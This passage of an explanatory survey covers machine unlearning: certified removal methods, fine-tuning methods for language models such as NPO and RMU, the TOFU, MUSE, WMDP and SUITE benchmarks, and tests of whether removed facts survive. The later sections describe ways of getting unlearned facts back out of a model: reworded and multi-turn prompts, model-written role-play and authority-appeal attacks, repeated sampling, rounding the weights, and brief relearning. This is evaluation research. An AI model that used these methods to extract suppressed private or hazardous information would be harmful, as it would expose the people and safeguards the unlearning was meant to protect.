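For the earlier model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the remaining gradient at θ̂ = 4 is 6 and the Hessian is 3. The step therefore changes the estimate to 4 − 6/3 = 2, exactly the value that retraining without the 10 would give.

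The step reaches the retrained value exactly because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. Suppose the loss on a number x were (x − θ)⁴ instead. Training on all four numbers would give about 5.16, and retraining without the 10 would still give 2. But the curvature now decreases as θ moves from 5.16 toward 2, so a step based on the curvature at 5.16 is too short. It stops at about 3.97, which is still clearly influenced by the 10.

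Guo and colleagues measure the size of this trace by the gradient that remains after the step. If s is the step and H′ the average curvature along it, the remaining gradient is g + H′s. Since g = −Hs, this equals (H′ − H)s, which is zero if the curvature doesn't change. Let C be the largest gradient any example can have, λ the strength of a penalty on large parameters, γ the rate at which an example's curvature can change and n the number of training examples. The step is then no longer than 2C / (λ(n − 1)), and the curvature changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step. Multiplying these together gives

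‖remaining gradient‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

so the trace shrinks as the dataset grows.

Even a small remaining gradient can reveal something about the deleted example, for instance through its direction. To hide it, the developer draws a random vector b before training, keeps it secret and adds the term b·θ to the loss. If the Newton step leaves a gradient u, the resulting parameters are exactly those that perfect retraining would have produced with b − u as the secret vector. If b is usually much larger than u, then b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer can hardly tell whether the developer used the Newton step or retrained the model.

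Each removal can add to the remaining gradient, so the developer keeps a running total of the bounds on these additions. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the developer must retrain once the total exceeds σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). More noise allows more deletions but makes the classifier less accurate. Removing four examples in one step adds sixteen times the worst-case bound for one example, while removing them one by one and recomputing the Hessian each time adds only four times that bound.

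On a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, the method supported more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, though accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Guo and colleagues also found that typical handwritten digits were easy to remove, but oddly shaped ones were hard because the model had adapted to their details. This suggests that arbitrary data, such as a phone number, would also be hard to remove.

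The Instagram-trained network and the photograph classifier were separate parts of the system, and the certificate covers only the classifier, which was the last layer. The network had learned from a billion Instagram images and turned each photograph into a list of numbers for the classifier. If such a network has to learn from private data, the developer can train it with differential privacy, and the two values of ε add up to the total. This combination reached 71.2% accuracy on pictures of house numbers, with support for ten removals and a total ε of about 0.1, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

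### How many deletions a model can take

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) asked in *Remember What You Want to Forget* how many examples a developer can remove before the model becomes noticeably worse on new data. They defined deletion capacity as the largest number of examples, m, that a developer can remove while keeping the expected loss on new data within α of the best possible, no matter which m examples people ask to delete.

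For convex losses, Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, worked out the capacity of methods that keep nothing but the trained model. Up to a constant factor, it is

m ≈ nεα / √(d ln(1/δ))

where d is the number of parameters. With a million examples, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 300 deletions. A model with a hundred times as many parameters could take only about 30.

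Developers can increase the capacity by storing extra information about the training data. With Sekhari and colleagues' method, capacity shrinks with d^¼ instead of d^½, where d is the number of parameters. That is a tenfold difference at 10,000 parameters, but the method requires storing d² numbers. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) later presented a method whose capacity does not shrink with the number of parameters, as long as the deleted data resembles the rest.

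Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* why a developer may have to store information besides the trained model. Training discards information that a later deletion may need, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, suppose the model is the mean of its training data. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and so is the mean of −2 and 10. Removing the 10 should give 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, but a developer who kept only the 4 can't know which answer is right.

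Huang and Canonne point out that keeping that information creates a risk, because someone may steal it. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes a weaker definition that gives developers a reason to store less. It protects only against an attacker who can see what the system has stored, rather than one who may know all the remaining training data.

### Noisy training

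For models with many parameters, even one Newton step needs too much memory, so other methods use ordinary gradient steps. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) compares its own method with two of these. Descent-to-Delete continues training on the retain set and adds noise at the end. If the loss has a least curvature m and a greatest curvature L, each step shrinks the distance to the retrained model by a factor of at least

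(L − m) / (L + m)

With L = 9 and m = 1, the factor is 0.8, so 21 steps close 99% of the gap. Langevin unlearning instead adds noise at every step of both the original training and the unlearning.

When the loss has a single minimum, extra computation can reduce the noise needed. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that if an algorithm gets within a distance r of the retrained minimum, the noise it needs is proportional to r. A few more passes over the retained data are enough to make r much smaller.

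Deep networks have many minima, so continued training may never approach the retrained model. Earlier certified methods for them assumed that the loss was smooth, and most also required a known limit on how quickly its gradient can change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. Koloskova and colleagues removed these assumptions. Their method first shrinks the parameters, if necessary, until their overall length is at most C₀. It then takes training steps on the retain set only:

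θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [clip(gₜ) + λθₜ] + noise

Here gₜ is the gradient, and "clip" shortens it to a length of at most C₁. The guarantee comes from comparing this run with the same procedure started from the retrained model. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and each step's clipped gradients can add at most 2ηC₁ to that distance, for any loss function. With enough noise at each step, the two runs become statistically hard to tell apart. Halving ε requires four times the noise variance. After the noisy steps, the developer trains normally on the retain set to recover the performance lost.

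The main experiments used very small networks, with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In one CIFAR-10 run, the noise reduced accuracy to almost zero, but repairing the network to 50% accuracy took 23 passes over the data, compared with 30 when starting over. They also added three new layers to a larger network already trained on public images, and changed only those layers to remove the data. The certificate still covers the whole model because the older layers came from public data and stayed the same. For pictures in 100 categories, reaching 60% accuracy took 32 passes, compared with 34 when starting over. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy on the same pictures, even at ε = 50.

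In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small vision transformer, the same general type of network as a language model. The vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 further training steps.

They also give a reason to doubt that such a method can save much computation. The certificate holds for any two starting models, including one with random parameters. If unlearning and repair usually turn the trained model into a good one within some number of steps, the same steps must usually turn the random model into a good one, which would make them a fast way to retrain. A method with this kind of guarantee therefore can't be both accurate and much faster than the best available retraining. If the argument is right, the savings that Koloskova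 and colleagues measured may be partly due to comparison with a slow retraining recipe.

Dolgova and Stich avoid the problem by giving up the guarantee for arbitrary starting models. They replace the distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, and they add noise to one block of parameters at a time. When they removed one category from CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 83.4% accuracy in less than a minute, compared with 86.1% after 46 minutes of retraining. The certificate's reliability depends on the estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs with and without the deleted data. The developer has to repeat those runs if the kind of deletion changes substantially.

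### Training towards the predicted outputs

Datamodel matching uses data attribution to remove training data's influence. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Attribute-to-Delete* to solve what they call the missing targets problem. Many unlearning methods raise the model's loss on the forget set without a way to determine when to stop. They should stop at the loss a retrained model would have, which differs from one example to the next. For instance, given Marta's city, a model that was never trained on her pages would still assign a fairly high probability to her area code, but it could predict the other seven digits of her phone number no better than chance. Training that makes all ten digits less likely can push the area code's probability too low before it has lowered the others enough.

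Datamodels, which predict a model's outputs from the examples in its training data, can supply the missing targets. If f(x) is the trained model's output on an example x and βᵢ(x) is the estimated effect of training example i on it, the predicted output after retraining is

h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x)

with the sum running over the forget set. The developer computes h for the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, then fine-tunes the model until its outputs match.

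Georgiev and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers by comparing the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. When the targets were the actual outputs of retrained models, fine-tuning came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Predicted targets worked nearly as well. Earlier fine-tuning methods often produced models further from the retrained ones than the original model was.

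These figures exclude the computation for the datamodels, which the researchers estimated by training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. A developer can reuse the datamodels for later requests, but training that many models is feasible only when the models are small. Estimating the effects with TRAK took a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though still better than those of the earlier methods. More accurate attribution, such as the exact influence function that Ilyas and Engstrom compute, could improve the targets.

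Copies are still a problem because the formula adds up the separate effect of each page. In the simplified case where any one of Marta's four pages is enough to teach the model her number, each page has a coefficient of 1/8 if every random subset includes each page with probability ½. The formula then predicts that a model trained without any of the four pages would produce the number with probability 1 − 4/8 = ½, although the true probability is close to zero. A model fine-tuned towards that prediction would still produce her number half the time.

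Datamodel matching also has no certificate for deep networks. The tests show that the outputs are similar on the examples tried, but they provide little evidence about what information remains in the parameters. The method must predict ten outputs per picture for a classifier with ten categories, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. Georgiev and colleagues say that extending the method to that many outputs would require further techniques.

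### What keeps the guarantees from large language models

Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all the methods with proofs were developed for models that classify or predict, and that they don't carry over directly to generative models. The hardest assumption to replace is that the training loss has a single minimum. If it does, further training moves the old model toward the retrained one, and noise only has to hide the small difference that remains. Otherwise, noise has to cover the whole distance between two finished models. Clipping makes the proof valid for any network, but it doesn't reduce that distance.

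This gets worse as models get larger. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters has a length of about σ√d, while a clipped gradient can't be longer than C₁ however large the model is. If σ stays the same, going from the 20,000 parameters that Koloskova and colleagues used to 8 billion makes the noise about 630 times longer. They name this as a limit of their method. Adding noise to one block at a time helps, but it relies on a shorter distance that would have to come from repeated training runs. For a large language model, those runs would cost more than the retraining the company wanted to avoid.

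Unlearning only in the last layers, as several of the experiments did, would not help Marta either. It assumes that the data used in the first, long phase of training never needs removing, and her four web pages are part of that data.

Differential privacy requires neither a single minimum nor an estimate of the distance between models, so a developer could in principle apply it to all of training. The developer would have to accept the loss of accuracy before anyone had asked for a deletion, and decide how many pages about one person the guarantee should cover. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per page and Marta's bicycle ad has spread to 50 sites, ε for all the copies together is 50, which is too weak a guarantee to protect her.

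## Unlearning by further training in language models

A company that can't retrain its language model or prove anything about it can still fine-tune the model until it stops outputting Marta's number. This is called heuristic unlearning, and it is the main approach for language models. It needs no shards or logs and works on existing models, but nobody can tell in advance what the parameters will still hold.

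### Why behaviour became the goal

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a retrained model can't serve as the reference for unlearning in language models, because retraining takes too much computation and outsiders have no access to the training data of commercial models. The survey therefore sets a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the content of the forget set and should keep everything else.

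The meaning of "forget set" has also changed. Requests often concern a person, a book or an ability, and researchers usually build the forget set by collecting or writing texts about that target. The company could write twenty questions and answers about Marta's number and train on those, without finding the choir page or the forum post. But success on the twenty questions would be no evidence that the pages' other effects on the model are gone.

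Most methods then minimise a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

The first term is low when the model no longer produces the target, the second is low when it still does well on other text, and λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method reverses the sign of the training step, so that the loss on a forget text x goes up instead of down:

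θ′ = θ + η ∇ℓ(x, θ)

This only loosely undoes the original training on x, because the parameters have changed a great deal since then.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Suppose the model gives the correct next digit of Marta's number a probability p. Each step pushes down the digit's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, with a strength of 1 − p. The push is only 0.01 when p is 99%, but it rises to 0.99 when p has fallen to 1%, and it stays close to 1 as p falls further. Unlike ordinary training, which slows down as it succeeds, gradient ascent speeds up, and the loss −log p has no upper limit at which it could stop.

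When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a small forget set from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model came closest to a retrained one after six steps, then rapidly got worse and began to produce gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

Most words in a forget text also have nothing to do with the target. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there affects its understanding of the phrase "my name is", which it should keep, more than its knowledge of the novels. Some later methods therefore apply the loss only to the key tokens, which in Marta's case would be the digits.

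Making one answer less likely through gradient ascent mostly promotes the next most likely one. If the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron" and training makes "Ron" less likely, it will switch to "Hermione". Gradient ascent doesn't train the model toward a replacement answer, and it leaves intact any associations that lead to the same fact but aren't used in the forget texts.

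### Adding a retain term

Researchers usually combine gradient ascent with training on a retain set, the text that the model should keep. One version, gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on that set. Another penalises the model when its predictions on that set drift from the original model's.

The retain term protects only the kind of text it contains. It also does not limit the forget loss, which can eventually outweigh it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, models trained by gradient ascent with a retain term still collapsed, though in some cases later than without one.

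Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that unlearning methods that train on the correct answers in the retain set lose more of the model's other knowledge than methods that match the original model's predictions. This is probably because a correct answer specifies only one token at each position, while the original predictions also give the probability of every alternative.

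### Replacement answers and the Harry Potter model

A developer can train the model to give a different answer instead of only making the original answer less likely. The crudest replacement is "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tend to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted replacements a model would have given if it had never read the Harry Potter novels. They worked with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and built the replacements in several steps.

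They first had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded which next tokens the original model predicted. Some of these predictions still pointed to the novels, so they also fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the books, which made it even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. Wherever this reinforced copy gave a token a higher raw score, they lowered that token's score:

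v = v_generic − α max(0, v_reinforced − v_generic)

Here v_generic holds the original model's scores on the text with substitutes, v_reinforced holds the reinforced copy's scores on the real text, and α was 5. The token with the highest score in v became the new label. They then fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the novels, with these labels in place of the true next words.

A character could now say "Hi, my name is Jon" right after the text had called him Harry. Training on such sentences made the model inconsistent, so the researchers left repeated names out of the loss.

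The final fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original training. It reduced the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" from 22% to practically zero. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model then described him as a British actor, writer and director. Scores on general tests fell slightly, for example from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion.

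The method weakens the links between names that appear together in the training passages, but other links survive. The model still listed "Hogwarts" first when asked for famous fictional schools. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it also answered questions about Harry Potter in Russian. Eldan and Russinovich warn that the model may forget more than intended, such as the Wikipedia article about the books. They also doubt that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and more abstract ideas.

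### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens each step as the forget text becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a common way of training chatbots, in which the model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. NPO uses only the rejected answer. Let r be the probability the model now gives the forget text divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is

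L_forget = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to what the model can gain by making the text ever less likely. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the weight w is 1 at the start, when r = 1. The weight falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 when the text is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, w approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

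Many experiments use β = 0.1, which makes the weight fall much more slowly as r shrinks. At r = 0.01 the weight is still 0.77. But r is computed over the whole answer, so it can become tiny even if each token's probability changes only moderately. If an answer has 50 tokens and each becomes half as likely, r is about 10⁻¹⁵ and the weight is 0.06. Unlearning therefore slows down sooner on long answers than on short ones such as a phone number. A variant called SimNPO divides the answer's log-probability by its length and drops the comparison with the original model.

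For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The slower movement has a drawback, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does.

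NPO also has the missing targets problem that Georgiev and colleagues described. It has no information about how likely the answer should be, so it lowers the probability of Marta's area code along with that of the other seven digits.

Reversing a question can recover facts that a model was trained to forget with NPO. Peleg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, using direct questions such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. To test it, they asked each question in 15 wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if no answer revealed it. After NPO, direct questions still revealed 16% of the facts, while reversed questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, revealed 92%.

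### Pushing activations in a random direction

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations and not on its answers. Let M(x, θ) be the activations at one chosen layer for a text x, and let θ₀ be the original parameters. The two losses, averaged over their texts, are

L_forget = ‖M(x_forget, θ) − c u‖²

L_retain = ‖M(x_retain, θ) − M(x_retain, θ₀)‖²

The vector u points in a random direction and c sets its length. On a forget text, the chosen layer learns to output nearly the same meaningless vector every time, so later layers receive little useful information. On other text, the layer should behave as before.

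*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and also describes a version named CUT, which has a less arbitrary target. CUT takes the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it, and pushes the activations in that direction. It changes the parameters of only three layers. The other layers, including the later ones that normally turn activations into an answer, stay the same, so most of what the model uses to produce the knowledge may still be there.

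*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features carry the knowledge. In the Challenger tests, for example, the model produced a string of repeated words after RMU when asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". Every capitalised "Challenger" caused this, but the lowercase "challenger" did not.

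After RMU, direct questions revealed only 4% of the facts, while reversed questions revealed all of them. The model's reaction to the name probably explains much of this difference, since a question that asks for the shuttle's name can't contain it. But even when Peleg and colleagues added reversed questions to the training data, such questions still revealed 96% of the facts.

### What TOFU counts as success

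Three benchmarks for these methods have shaped the field, and each defines success differently. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Producing the retrained model therefore takes just one more fine-tuning run, without the chosen authors.

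For each question about a removed author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

R = average P(wrong answer) / P(correct answer)

TOFU's truth ratio compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer, adjusting each probability for the length of the answer. If the model has forgotten the author, the wrong answers should be about as likely, relative to the correct one, as they are in the retrained model. TOFU then compares the two models' truth ratios with a statistical test, and the p-value is the "forget quality". Researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as success. A separate score measures the model's usefulness on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

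A high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and with few questions it can miss a large one. The test measures the largest gap between the two models in the share of questions below any given truth ratio. With two authors, there are 40 questions, and the gap must be about 0.3 for the test to detect it. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.1 is enough. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a nearly perfect forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, but this is weaker evidence of forgetting than the same score would be for 20 authors.

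TOFU is also easier than Marta's case in that its facts enter the model late, from a single known source, while her number came from four pages scattered through the main training run.

### What MUSE and WMDP count

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They too fine-tune models that had not seen the material, so they can compare the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. MUSE checks whether the unlearned model can continue the texts word for word or answer questions about them, and whether a membership test still detects them. It also measures the model's performance on the retain set, and how this changes with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

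Unlearning the Harry Potter novels should not reduce a model's score on questions about them to zero, because the model can learn some of the answers from other training data. A model trained only on a Harry Potter fan wiki scored 28.9 out of 100 on these questions, compared with 59.4 for a model trained on both the wiki and the novels. Gradient ascent reduced the second model's score to zero, but that model then also scored zero on the wiki material it was supposed to keep.

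WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, including 1,273 on biology, that researchers use to test whether unlearning can make models safer. It has no retrained model for comparison. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. An unlearning method succeeds if it brings the model's score close to that level while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stays about the same. The forget set consists of scientific papers and other documents rather than the WMDP questions, so a model can't do well on this test just by memorizing which questions to fail.

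A four-option multiple-choice exam is a narrow test of what a model knows. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP and also had the models write free answers. It concluded that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning worked. NPO and similar methods tended to make models forget too much and damage their writing on the topics they were meant to forget, and this largely did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. RMU and related methods preserved fluent writing better. For models trained to refuse, the most probable answer letter is a poor guide to whether the model would refuse an open question.

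### Damage to nearby knowledge

Unlearning usually does the most damage to knowledge closely related to what is being removed. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove a model's knowledge of ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse and its answers about real authors somewhat worse, while its general knowledge barely changed. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed knowledge of hazardous subjects. Their model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

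The method used general Wikipedia text as its retain set. The researchers had also collected harmless texts on biology and computer security, which should have protected that kind of knowledge, but the method worked better without them. Training on texts so close to the target seemed to reteach the model what it was meant to forget.

Peleg and colleagues describe the difficulty as an asymmetry. The model has to forget a few facts under every possible wording, including indirect questions, while retaining everything else it knows, which nobody can list. Unlearning should therefore remove only the targeted facts, and the developer's examples have to define the boundary between those facts and the rest.

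Their benchmark, SUITE, sets out this boundary in detail. For the Challenger disaster, its retain questions range from other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, to other shuttles, other accidents and more distant subjects. Some questions share only a word with the target, like one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean, or only its form, like one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

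Testing only on the retain questions used in training would have missed most of the damage. When the researchers trained with direct questions and only loosely related retain questions, NPO raised accuracy on those retain questions from 27.7% to 76.5%, because the model had learned their answers. On new questions from the same subjects, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The original model's accuracy on facts about the shuttle itself was 44%, and most methods reduced it to zero.

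Better examples helped almost every method. With SUITE's training questions, NPO left 12% of the Challenger facts exposed under the worst wording, down from 96%. After gradient difference, the model kept far more of its other knowledge, answering 45.2% of the retain questions correctly instead of 23.8%. The original model answered 51.1% correctly. RMU was the exception, since some wording still revealed every fact. SUITE's retain questions avoid the forgotten facts one by one, which a collection of biology papers can't do, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' experience with nearby retain texts.

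### The best results so far

Peleg and colleagues also introduced JensUn++, which trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information". Some training examples begin with part of the true answer and then switch to the refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to answer. On retain questions, the model is trained to match the original model's predictions. The method also rescales the forget loss during training so that neither forgetting nor retention dominates.

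They tested it by removing four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The comparison included PDU, which treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints, and JensUn, the predecessor of the new method. The results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Method | Target facts still revealed | Gibberish answers on the target topics | Other facts answered correctly | Closest facts answered correctly |
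|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

JensUn++ left 3 of the 100 target facts exposed, all from the last topic. On a similar-sized model from Mistral, it also left 3% exposed, but accuracy on the closest facts fell further, from 38.7% to 29.3%.

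The damage barely showed up on general exams. After NPO, the Llama model scored 58.2% on MMLU, slightly above its original 58.0%, even though it had lost about ten percentage points on the other facts in SUITE.

Gibberish can also do harm if it reads like fact. When asked about a well-known episode in Britney Spears's life, the model trained with NPO generated a different scandal that never happened. Similarly, a chatbot could stop giving out Marta's number and give out a stranger's instead.

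The JensUn++ figures call for some caution because the researchers tested the method on their own benchmark and tuned it on one of the four topics. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the test covered only four requests, while a large company might receive many more. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier methods damaged the model more with each further request.

SUITE also counts a refusal as forgetting, so a model with a good score may still have the fact in its parameters. Bogen and colleagues would call such a refusal suppression. For Marta, a company could write training questions that ask for her number directly, whose number it is, or how to reach the former head of the choir. It would pair them with questions about the choir's concerts and other people's numbers, which the model should still answer.

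## Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A model that no longer outputs Marta's number may have lost it, or may only have been trained not to produce it. Nobody can tell which by reading billions of parameters, so researchers try to bring the knowledge back and measure how hard that is. If an unlearned model needs far less training to learn a fact than a model never trained on it, and nothing in the test itself, such as the texts used for the extra training, explains the difference, then the unlearned model's parameters still hold something about the fact.

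The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory this way in 1885. He relearned lists of syllables that he could no longer recite and recorded how much practice he saved. For a model, the equivalent is

savings = 1 − N_unlearned / N_new

where each N is the number of training steps a model needs to reach the same accuracy. If a model that never knew the facts needs 1,000 steps and the unlearned model needs 50, the savings are 95%. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points to research from the 1980s and 1990s that found such savings in simple neural networks. Training those networks on unrelated associations could even restore forgotten ones.

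Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

### Asking in another way

Some tests change only the question, without the extra training. A model that answers correctly must contain the answer, unless it could have guessed it or the question revealed it. Peleg and colleagues did this with reversed questions, which revealed 92% of the Challenger facts after NPO. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made small, harmless changes to existing benchmarks and found that the original versions overstate how well unlearning works.

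A user can also try to draw out a fact over several turns. The tests in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) include short dialogues that introduce clues one at a time, and prompts that mix a person the model was meant to forget with one it should remember. Automated attacks may understate how much a patient person can extract. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) mention a model unlearned with RMU that withstood many automated attacks but not handwritten ones.

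The largest recent test comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, which announced it in November 2026 as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* In the paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 invented TOFU authors. They then removed two authors using NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO separately. AltPO also trains the model on plausible alternative answers. TOFU's forget quality ranged from 0.765 to 0.999, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

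A second language model then wrote prompts to get the 40 removed facts back, and revised the prompts that failed. It used eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, multiple choice and requests to reason step by step. A third model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the true answer each response revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. The success rate averaged 72.8% for NPO and 84.3% for RMU, with the other two methods in between. It was 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

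These figures probably overstate how much the models still knew. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.924 with word overlap with the true answer. "Ana was born in Madrid, Spain" shares four of its six words with "Ana was born in Lisbon, Portugal" without revealing where she was born. When a person checked ten responses, two of those counted as successes were plausible but wrong, and one that revealed the fact fell just below the threshold.

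A model fine-tuned on only the other 198 authors would show how much of the success rate comes from guessing and lenient rating. If it also scored around 75%, the attacks would have recovered almost nothing.

When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, they found leaks in only 2.95% of cases, and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. They measured leaks by word overlap with the reference answer. If the models replied in those three languages, a correct answer would have shared almost no words with an English reference, so this result is weak evidence of forgetting.

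### Repeated attempts and rounded parameters

Many benchmarks check only one answer per question, but as with the extraction of phone numbers, repeating the question reveals more. If an unlearned model gives out Marta's number in 2% of its answers, 100 attempts have about an 87% chance of revealing it. *Leak@k*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces a score for the chance that forgotten knowledge reappears within k random samples. Its tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP found leaks across methods and tasks. Some of those hits would be lucky guesses if the answer were a birthplace or multiple-choice, but 100 guesses would almost never produce the right seven-digit number.

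Compressing a model can undo unlearning, even without specially worded prompts. Developers often round a model's parameters to 4 bits, or 16 possible values, so that it fits on smaller machines. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to protect other knowledge. On average, the models retained 21% of what they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

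This happens because unlearning had moved most parameters by less than a rounding step. For example, if the allowed values are 0.025 apart and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.051 to 0.058, both numbers round to 0.05, so compressing the model undoes the change.

Even switching between two 16-bit number formats can expose information that unlearning seemed to have removed. In an example from *ReLearn* (2025), an unlearned model completed a sentence about a man's address by repeating the word "at" 128 times. In a format that keeps fewer digits, the same model gave his street and house number. The researchers had unlearned it using a method with an add-on meant to withstand rounding. A model unlearned with *ReLearn*'s own method, which trains on vague replacement answers, gave a vague answer in both formats, though this is one example chosen by the method's developers.

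Rounding a model's weights gives unusually clean evidence of hidden knowledge. It uses no text about the forgotten facts, so it can't teach them to the model, and any that return were still there.

### A few examples of something else

Relearning tests fine-tune the unlearned model briefly and ask the questions again. The best-known result concerns a model that researchers had unlearned with RMU on WMDP's biology questions. As Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, recount, Łucki and colleagues measured its accuracy at three points:

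| Model | Accuracy on the biology questions |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% |
| After unlearning | 29.9% |
| After fine-tuning on five retain-set examples | 62.4% |

The five examples restored 94% of the lost accuracy. They came from the texts the model was supposed to keep, and five texts can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

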